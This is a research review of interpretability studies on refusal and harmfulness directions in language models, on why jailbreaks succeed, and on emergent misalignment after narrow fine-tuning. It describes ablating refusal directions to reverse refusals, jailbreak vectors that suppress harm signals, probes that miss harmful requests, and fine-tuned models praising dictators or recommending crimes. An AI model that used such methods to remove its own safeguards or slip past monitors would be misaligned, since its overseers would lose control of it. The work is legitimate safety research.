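Models may also refuse harmless requests, for example because they can't see a photograph they are asked to describe or because a question lacks necessary information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to each other than to directions for refusals due to missing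 information or abilities.

Steering along these different directions had much the same effect. In Gemma, each of the 11 raised the refusal rate from 50% to at least 92% on prompts the model should refuse, and from 50% to at least 93% on harmless prompts. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, so the comparison at weaker steering is also useful. It showed a similar trade-off, although refusals rose more gradually for several of the categories unrelated to safety. The one clear exception at full strength was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on how often the model refused, leaving the rates at 50% on prompts it should refuse and 47% on harmless ones.

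The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human, while steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. Some features were active across many categories of refusal, and others in only one or a few. The shared features could control whether the model refuses, while the others could control the wording.

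The study reports that ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated safety-related refusals, while the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several other categories. But in a separate test on a common pool of prompts, ablating the general safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. These results are hard to reconcile, and the low reversal rates are surprising given how well a single direction worked for Arditi and colleagues.

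In the same test, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals. A shared component could explain the contrast. If each category's direction were an equal mix of a shared direction and a part specific to that category, any two would have a cosine of 0.5. Ablating one would remove half of the signal along the shared direction, while ablating the average of all 11 would remove 92%. A model could easily still refuse with half of that signal left, but not with only 8%.

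*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares two categories in more detail, also in Gemma 2 9B. One direction separates harmful requests from neutral questions, and the other separates questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same neutral questions. The cosine between the two directions is 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

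Much of that 75-degree angle could come from the estimation method. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to ten prompts per category, and with 3,584 numbers in each activation, many directions can separate so few examples perfectly. Their harmful direction is about 47 degrees from the difference-in-means direction for the same two categories.

Removing the features associated with the harmful direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every question about itself. Removing those associated with the other direction lowered the refusal rate for questions about the model from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. According to a language model judge, however, evasive replies replaced most of the formal refusals lost in the second intervention, and only 10% of the outputs were neither refusals nor evasions.

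Khindkar and Povarova then added a harmful difference-in-means direction while the model was answering questions about itself. The model still mostly refused, but its refusals contained about four times as many words about danger and harm (10.4 per 100 tokens instead of 2.6). Adding random vectors of the same size did not increase this rate. The direction therefore influences the wording of a refusal even when the model has another reason to refuse.

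### Several mechanisms or several handles

Khindkar and Povarova ask whether each direction belongs to its own refusal circuit or whether two detectors feed the same one. To test this, they removed the features at an early, a middle and a late layer and measured compliance on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Layer | Harmful features removed: change for harmful requests | Self-reference features removed: change for questions about the model |
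|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 |

They conclude that the different patterns are evidence for separate circuits. But two detectors that work at different depths would produce different patterns even if they fed a single refusal circuit. Also, removing the harmful features at layer 31 raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova attribute this to layer 31's role in producing the language of refusal, which is what a shared final stage would do. With only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, we can't tell from the measurements which account is right.

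The best evidence for a shared stage comes from tracing a steering vector's effect through the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways: taking a difference in means, training a vector to make the model produce example responses, and training one to make it prefer some responses over others. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

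For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for its circuit, the set of connections between later parts of the model that carry its effect. They measured the effect as m, the score of the next token that the steered model prefers minus the score of the one that the unsteered model prefers. They then steered the model while holding every connection outside a candidate circuit C at its unsteered value, and calculated

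faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

If steering raises m from −2 to 6 in the full model but only to 4.8 when the circuit alone can respond, faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. For the difference-in-means vector, about 10% of the connections were enough to reach this level, and the rest carried almost none of the effect.

The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. At least these three vectors therefore act through largely the same mechanism, even though they point in quite different directions.

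This does not show that every refusal direction uses the same circuit, because the three vectors acted at the same layer and Cheng and colleagues had obtained them all specifically to control refusal. The method also counts connections between whole components of the model, and two signals could pass through the same component but remain separate inside it.

Three arrangements would give different results for two refusal directions, A and B:

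| Arrangement | Ablate A when both are active | Block A's circuit, then add B | Do some requests activate only one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete mechanisms | still refuses | refuses | possibly |
| Two inputs to a shared stage | refuses less or not at all | does not refuse | yes |
| Two estimates of one direction | refuses less or not at all | does not refuse | no |

The evidence best fits two or more directions feeding into a shared stage. Ablating one of Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions reduces refusal, and different types of request depend on different directions, which suggests separate inputs. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues tested work through largely the same circuit, which suggests a shared stage. This last finding is the weakest evidence, because it comes from small models and the vectors may all be estimates of one direction.

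The experiment in the middle column would be a better test if A and B were representationally independent directions, or directions for clearly different reasons to refuse. Researchers would find each direction's circuit, block one circuit and check whether the other direction could still cause refusal, then swap the two. If each direction still worked with the other's circuit blocked, the model would have two mechanisms. If blocking either circuit disabled both directions, they would share a necessary stage. Blocking random circuits of equal size would show whether the loss of refusal came from general damage to the model.

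Steering might activate a circuit that the model doesn't normally use, so the test should also include refusals that occur without steering. Suppose a model refuses one request because the request is harmful and another because the model can't see images. Researchers could trace both refusals, block the connections that carry the first, and see whether the model still refuses the second. They would also need harmful requests that activate both independent directions, because these two reasons for refusing could have separate mechanisms even if all refusals of harmful requests depended on a single mechanism.

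## Reading harmfulness by token position, type of harm and language

If refusal is a shared stage with several inputs, the model's representation of harmfulness is probably one of them. That representation could depend on one direction or many. The number of directions matters for monitoring, because a monitor is most useful when a model represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. Researchers have looked for a common harmfulness direction across token positions, types of harm, models, languages and jailbreaks.

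### Before and after the end of the request

Chat software wraps each request in a template, so a few fixed tokens always follow the request and mark the start of the reply. When Zhao and colleagues deleted these tokens, the share of harmful requests that models refused fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3, and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. All the information in a request is already available at its last token, so they suspected that models form much of the decision to refuse afterwards, on the template tokens.

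To test this, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that a model refused (μ₁) and of harmless requests that it answered (μ₂). They then scored the activation h of any other request by

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

and assigned it to the first group if s was positive. This is a linear probe in another form. If u₁ and u₂ are μ₁ and μ₂ scaled to length one, then

s = h·(u₁ − u₂) / |h|

so the sign of s depends only on the dot product of h with a fixed vector.

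The informative requests are harmful ones that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Their average scores reflected whether the request was harmful at the last token of the request, and whether the model refused it at the last template token, though on Llama 2 the second pattern appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues compared every position from two tokens before the end of the request to the last template token. The last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of request were sorted by harmfulness in all three models.

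These are averages, and the pattern is less clear for individual requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that averages s over all layers at the end of the request. Among harmful requests that the model had answered, it caught 93.9% on Llama 2 but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. The detector missed more than 40% of these requests on each of the two newer models, which may have answered them because they did not represent them as harmful.

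Zhao and colleagues also plotted each request's harmfulness score, read at the end of the request, against its refusal score, read at the last template token. On Llama 2, the two scores rose together among requests the model handled correctly, meaning harmful ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. They describe this correlation as relatively strong but give no coefficient. The choice of requests partly guarantees it, because any measure of harm would correlate with any measure of refusal in such a sample. Among requests the model handled incorrectly, the harmless ones it refused had clearly low harmfulness scores, while many of the harmful ones it answered still had positive scores.

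### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions on Llama 2 is low compared with the average of 0.57 between the refusal direction and the activations of refused requests. But it doesn't show that the two directions affect the model differently, which is why Zhao and colleagues appended a question about harm to each request. If a vector makes the model judge a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, to be harmful, the answer should move towards "Certainly". If it only makes the model produce the language of refusal, the answer should move towards "No". The full results, which include harmful requests and steering in the reverse direction, followed this pattern:

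| Request | Usual answer | Steering | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | towards harmfulness | moves to Certainly |
| Harmless | No | towards refusal | mostly stays No |
| Harmless | No | away from refusal | tends to become Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from harmfulness | moves to No |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from refusal | stays Certainly |

The second row is weak evidence on its own, because a vector with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The third row shows that the refusal direction does influence the answer, but in the opposite way from the harmfulness direction.

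Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when applied to the request alone. The request-only test is the fairer comparison because it uses the same tokens for both directions, and there only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. Zhao and colleagues also had to word the question differently for different models, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

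### Directions for different types of harm

Zhao and colleagues then computed separate directions for different categories of harm, using CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The directions also differed clearly between types of harm on Llama 3, but were more alike on Llama 2.

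To test whether the differences matter, the researchers gave Qwen2 harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and steered it away from harm using directions from different categories. The figures are for the best layer in each case.

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Share of answers that were "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
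| Average over all categories | 52% |

If the categories shared one direction and differed only by noise, the average vector should have worked about as well as the best of them. Its poor result suggests that the parts specific to each category matter. A simpler explanation is that the vector for political campaigning may have weakened the average. The vectors are raw differences of averages, so if the model represents campaigning requests as only mildly harmful, their vector could have a smaller component along the shared direction. Repeating the test with vectors that all have the same component along the average direction would distinguish the two explanations.

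The detector often missed unfamiliar types of harm when it used Qwen2 or Llama 3. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it caught 20% to 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. This rose to between 83% and 96% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the dataset, such as 50 for sexual content. With Llama 2, it caught 80% to 94% without the extra examples, which they attribute to Llama 2's directions being more similar to one another. But the Llama 2 detector classified only 35.3% of safe messages correctly on another dataset, ToxicChat, so part of its apparent generality may be a tendency to flag text whether or not it is harmful.

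### Fifty-five probes and one main direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached a quite different result with the same collection of questions in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the subconcept study mentioned earlier, in which new probes still worked after the first ones were removed. They trained a linear probe for each of 55 narrow types of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, using ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe. Unlike most of the work described so far, the main experiments probed the outputs of attention blocks rather than the residual stream. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes averaged about 90% accuracy.

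Each probe has a weight vector, and Shah and colleagues asked how many dimensions these 55 vectors occupy. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the vectors have the greatest total squared component, σ₁², then the best direction at right angles to it, with σ₂², and so on. Their effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

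In Llama's probes, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total at every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2's probes also had one dominant direction, but it accounted for a smaller share.

Shah and colleagues don't report cosine similarities between the probes, but the effective rank limits how low they can be. If all 55 vectors have the same length and one direction accounts for 95% of the total, the typical cosine between two of them is at least about 0.95, which means an angle of at most about 18 degrees. If ten vectors all had cosines of 0.6 with one another, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, one direction would account for only 64% of the total and the effective rank would be 9.

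Both studies compared every type of harm with harmless prompts that were not specific to it, which can make directions look more alike than they are. For example, if the representations of harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0) and those of two types of harm average (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), the difference vectors have a cosine of 0.96. But the 10 might reflect only that the harmful prompts are questions from one dataset and the harmless ones are instructions from another. Without that shared component, the vectors would be orthogonal.

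Several of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that something like this happened. Their probes for weapons and for data theft both gave high scores to the words "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". The probe scores didn't carry over well to other datasets. When the researchers used all 55 probes together to separate harmful requests from mathematics problems, accuracy on Llama averaged 65%. When they grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. With ten harmful prompts per probe, much of the difference between the probes could be noise.

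### How many directions fit into a few dimensions

Even if the effective rank is right, it counts dimensions, not directions. A plane has two dimensions but contains infinitely many directions. If any two directions must be at least 60 degrees apart, six fit in a plane, 12 in three dimensions and 24 in four.

An effective rank of 1 also allows some variety, because the threshold was 95% rather than 100%. A vector with 95% of its squared length along the main direction is 13 degrees away from it, so two such vectors can be up to 26 degrees apart if they lean in opposite directions. The component outside the main direction has 5% of the squared length, which makes it about 22% as long as the whole vector (√0.05 ≈ 0.22). It could still affect the output if the model's later layers amplify it.

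Harmfulness is easier to monitor if it occupies a low-dimensional space, but one linear probe may not be enough, because types of harm can have different directions within that space. Suppose three types of harm move activations along (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), each 60 degrees from the next. A monitor has to record only two numbers to detect all three. But a single linear probe along the middle direction would give the other two types half the score it gives the middle one, and a probe along the first direction would give the third type a negative score.

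### Steering along the main direction

Shah and colleagues steered models by subtracting the main direction v from the activations at five layers, keeping the length of each activation constant. A judge model rated 89% of Llama's replies to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench as safe without steering and 100% with strong enough steering, though Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Steering also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2, however, AutoDAN succeeded every time, with or without steering.

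It is unclear why the steering worked on Llama. Zhao and colleagues found that moving a request away from harmfulness made the model judge it to be harmless, which should lead to fewer refusals. But Shah and colleagues found that subtracting their harmfulness direction, v, made replies safer. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of a direction, since v and −v fit the data equally well, so subtracting v might have moved activations towards harm and caused refusals. Alternatively, v might represent harmful content in the model's own output, so that subtracting it suppresses that content. The share of safe replies can't distinguish these explanations, but counting refusals separately from harmless answers could.

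Shah and colleagues also did not compare v with random vectors of the same size. When they repeated the steering on the residual stream, they found no consistent improvement. These results show that the direction can affect safety in one model, but they are weak evidence that it is the direction the model uses to represent harm.

### Harm and refusal in other models

Most of these experiments used small, conventional chat models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. The harmfulness direction came from pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests for help embezzling an employer's funds versus help handling them honestly. On GPT-OSS, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were five standard deviations apart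 along this direction. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken from later in the text, so the two were nearly orthogonal, as in Zhao and colleagues' study.

But other cosines on the same model were much higher. The cosine was 0.977 when both directions came from the end of the request, though Reblitz-Richardson calls this close to tautological because the two directions then come from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the model's reasoning, the cosine was 0.49 after adjusting for differences in variance. Whether harm and refusal look separate therefore depends on which tokens and prompts the researcher uses to define them.

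Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the test in which the model answers a question about harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33% of the replies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% of those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a stricter version of the test, which used a random direction of the same length for comparison, the harmfulness direction changed none of Llama's replies and even pushed the model towards answering "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

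Such a control is especially important when there are only two possible answers, because a large enough vector can confuse a model into giving the other answer without changing its judgment. Zhao and colleagues reported success on an earlier Llama 3 model, but they compared the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction and with directions from other tokens, not with random ones. The answers did change as expected whichever way they steered the model, which confusion wouldn't easily explain. But the failure on Llama 3.1 means we can't assume that a harmfulness direction has the same causal role in every model.

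### One direction across six languages

If a model represents harm in only one way, it should use a similar direction in every language. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested this on Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. They translated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and computed a difference-in-means direction for each of six languages. In the middle of the network, the directions for the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction.

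These are the highest similarities in any of the comparisons except Shah and colleagues'. They show that the model represents the contrast between the two sets of requests in almost the same way across languages. That contrast may include more than harm, because translation also preserves the other differences in content. If the harmful requests mention computers more often than the harmless ones in English, they will also do so in Hindi.

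A shared direction also doesn't guarantee that one detector works equally well in every language. The English difference vector had a length of 37.4, while those for the Indian languages had lengths of 22 to 25. At a cosine of 0.9, the Indian-language vectors have projections of only about 20 to 23 onto the English direction. Suppose harmless requests average zero along this direction in all languages. A threshold halfway between the English averages would then be 18.7, just below the average for harmful requests in the Indian languages, so the detector could miss many of those requests.

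Kompella and Mahajan then compared the activations of replies that refused with those of replies that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. The difference between them was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an average cosine of at most 0.10. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer.

Although the two directions are nearly orthogonal, they are causally connected. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 while the model responded to harmful Indian-language requests that it would normally answer. The model then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% when they added random vectors of the same length. With the harmfulness direction added, it refused only 4% of harmless requests. The steering worked only when they repeated it at every step of the response. Adding the direction once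 made refusal words more likely at the next few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. So in this model, the harm signal seems to lead to refusal gradually, during the reasoning and the reply.

This would explain how a model can recognize harm in every language but refuse less reliably in some. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two at the last layer. The six languages could thus share the recognition of harm but not the later steps that produce a refusal, although a correlation with harm doesn't establish that an expert contributes to refusal.

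### What different jailbreaks have in common

If a model has one harmfulness direction, different jailbreaks might all succeed by weakening the signal along it. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) examined 26 types of jailbreak on seven models. For each type that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector by taking the average activation at the end of the request with the jailbreak and subtracting the average without it.

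On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66. On all of these models except MPT 7B, the vectors also pointed away from the harmfulness direction. The jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal much less on MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. The two types that lowered the signal most were not the most effective, and on Qwen1.5 14B, a jailbreak with a relatively small reduction worked on about 96% of requests.

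Ball and colleagues then subtracted jailbreak vectors while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including jailbreaks of a different type from the one that produced the vector. They repeated this after removing each vector's component along the harmfulness direction. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that still worked.

| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
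|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

On the first four models, removing the harmfulness component eliminated about half to three quarters of the vectors' advantage over random ones. On MPT 7B, removing it made almost no difference. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harmfulness signal is a central mechanism in almost all the models but not the only one.

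The transfer between types of jailbreak doesn't mean that they have a common cause. If a jailbreak vector points away from harmfulness, subtracting it adds harmfulness, which can make a model refuse even a harmless request. Subtracting it would therefore stop jailbreaks of all kinds, whatever made each of them succeed.

The drop in the harmfulness signal is more direct evidence, but it may partly be a drop in refusal. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that activations at the end of the instruction can encode the decision to refuse. To reduce this problem, they recomputed the harmfulness direction from all tokens of the request. The jailbreaks still lowered the signal, but by less on every model except MPT 7B. To confirm that the original direction was meaningful, they had used it to cause refusal, but Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction would also pass that test.

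Zhao and colleagues did separate the two signals, and found that persuasive jailbreaks, which argue for a request, sometimes made the model represent it as harmless. The other types mainly weakened the refusal signal, and the model still represented some of those requests as harmful when it reached the end of them. The researchers' detector caught only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasive jailbreaks, depending on the model, but at least 91% of the other types in five of six cases. A single harmfulness direction could explain both groups if persuasive jailbreaks weaken the signal along it and the other types prevent that signal from causing refusal.

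### Information that the model has but does not use

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information about harm that the probe detects. When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 directions from the attention outputs at five layers of Llama, the number of safe replies changed from 89 to 91 out of 100. The model may have used other information about harm that remained, since new probes could still detect it, or it may never have relied on the 55 directions.

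In Sarvam-30B, the difference between refusing and complying was large and easy to detect at the verdict, yet adding it to the activations caused at most one refusal in five attempts. This suggests that the most visible direction isn't always the best one for steering, though the sample is tiny and refusal directions have worked well in many other models. Fine-tuning can also change whether a model complies with harmful requests without much change in how it recognizes them. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed.

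Reblitz-Richardson measured the gap between detection and use more directly, on OLMo-3-7B. A probe could distinguish morally relevant text from neutral text with 100% accuracy throughout the model's training. To find out what the model uses, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and copied part of the information in one into the computation for the other, at the point where attention passes it to the last token before the reply. Because the copied values came from real requests, this test is less likely than steering to push activations outside their normal range. The result was the effect of copying that part, as a share of the effect of copying everything.

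| Copied part | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 5% | 3% |
| 3 moral directions | 46% | 27% |
| 8 moral directions | 59% | 22% |
| 16 moral directions | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral information continued to affect the model's moral-judgment signal, but the effect on its refusal signal leveled off after three directions. Copying only the harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm rather than on the model's broader moral knowledge. However, the refusal sample of 42 pairs was too small for a direct comparison of the two effects to establish the difference statistically. The 33% figure also implies that most of the effect on refusal came from something in the requests other than the harmfulness direction.

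A similar test on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. The moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, about the same as for moral judgment (79%), while the harmfulness direction alone reproduced 59%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal and the harmfulness direction 38%, but the sample was too small to show whether refusal depended less on moral information than judgment did. A harmfulness direction therefore contributes to refusal in several models, but its share varies, and it did not account for everything refusal depends on in any of these tests.

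A monitor can use information that the model itself doesn't use, as long as that information keeps accompanying harmful requests. But nothing in the model's own computation guarantees that it will, which is one way the benign-looking activations reported by Bailey and colleagues could arise.

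## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same harmful direction

Steering and ablation experiments compare directions inside one trained model. Researchers can also train copies of a model separately so that each misbehaves, then check whether the copies develop the same internal representation. They have done this mostly with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

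Betley, Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning (further training) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes can make it praise dictators or recommend crimes when answering unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Most later studies have a second model grade each answer from 0 to 100, and typically count it as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

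If training could equally easily find many internal representations that produce harmful behavior, separate runs on different data should find different ones. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so high cosines between the directions from separate runs would mean that something other than chance makes them similar.

### Evidence for a common direction

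In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that separately fine-tuned models arrive at similar misalignment directions. They computed each model's direction as a difference in means. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the cosines between these directions as mostly above 0.8. Two noisy estimates of a single direction would have a cosine of about 0.8 with each other if each had a cosine of 0.9 with that direction. According to Nadaf, ablating a misalignment direction lowered one model's misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%. A direction from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misalignment in others.

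In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning. They narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates, then kept the ten that caused the most misalignment when added to the original model's activations. Subtracting these features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

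The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation also rose in models trained on data that was only 5% incorrect, even though those models gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

The models differed in their other features, however. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models and 13 training sets, and also found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different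 ways. Some internal differences between runs may therefore reflect different behaviors rather than different ways of producing the same behavior.

### Shared attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different computations. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. They then looked for common parts among the models' attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

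For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tune's own misalignment direction. Three of the five heads with the largest effect were the same in all three fine-tunes. Three random draws of five heads from the 368 candidates would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

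Each fine-tuned model then answered questions with the outputs of its five heads replaced by those of the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three common heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the recipient preferred fixed misaligned answers to aligned ones. On average, the donor's heads restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the recipient's own heads.

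This is better evidence of a common mechanism than a high cosine, but it comes from nine test prompts and one training run per dataset. The medical model generated the answers used to define all three misalignment directions, which may make the models look more alike than they are. Some misalignment remained after replacement, so other parts of the models also contribute.

### A structure that precedes fine-tuning

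Nadaf compared three published fine-tunes of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same three kinds of advice. The changes fine-tuning made to their activations scored 0.90 on a measure of shared direction. Random weight changes of the same form scored 0.11, a more demanding baseline than the 0.014 for random vectors.

The common structure seems to exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf had the original model read the same response after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Adding this structure to the original model's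 activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how fine-tuning moved the same model's activations on training prompts and on test prompts. The 128 main directions of movement on training prompts were enough to reconstruct the movement on test prompts with average cosines of about 0.7 to 0.9, whereas a random 128-dimensional subspace would give about 0.16. This overlap helps explain why narrow training has broad effects, but it doesn't show whether different datasets lead to the same direction.

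### Where the directions differ

Li and colleagues tested this with a wider range of data. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, one from the Olmo family and one from Qwen, and rewrote some datasets as programming tasks without changing their content. One dataset contained harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
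|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Directions from conversational datasets agree, but agreement falls when one dataset is code. In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, ablating its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. If the code direction were just a noisy estimate of the medical one, ablating it should have lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Ruling out general disruption as the cause of the increase would require ablating random directions as well.

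These results seem to conflict with Nadaf's, in which code shared the common structure almost as fully as the other subjects. But Nadaf changed only the description of the speaker, while Li and colleagues compared different answers from fine-tuned models. A model can represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor similarly even if training on insecure code makes little use of that representation. The code-based directions may also include a difference between code and prose if misaligned answers contain more of one than the other.

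The training method also affects whether a model moves towards a misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, moved the activations towards the direction (a cosine of 0.17 for the smallest addition) and made 3.4% of answers misaligned. Training all the weights moved the activations slightly away from it (−0.10) and made only 0.3% of answers misaligned. The model can therefore learn to write insecure code without moving towards the misalignment direction. But training all the weights produced almost no broad misbehavior, so it isn't a second route to that behavior.

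### How robust the effect is

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again.

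Rao and colleagues also tracked the weights that LoRA adds, because earlier work had linked a sudden turn in these weights to the onset of misalignment. They saw one such turn, around step 200 of the first phase, but behavior didn't change with it, and later phases showed only irregular oscillations. This undermines the proposal to use such turns as a warning sign during training. It doesn't contradict the finding that finished models share an activation direction, which they did not measure. Their result on length is more relevant to that finding, because a consistent difference in length or style between misaligned and aligned answers would also raise the cosines.

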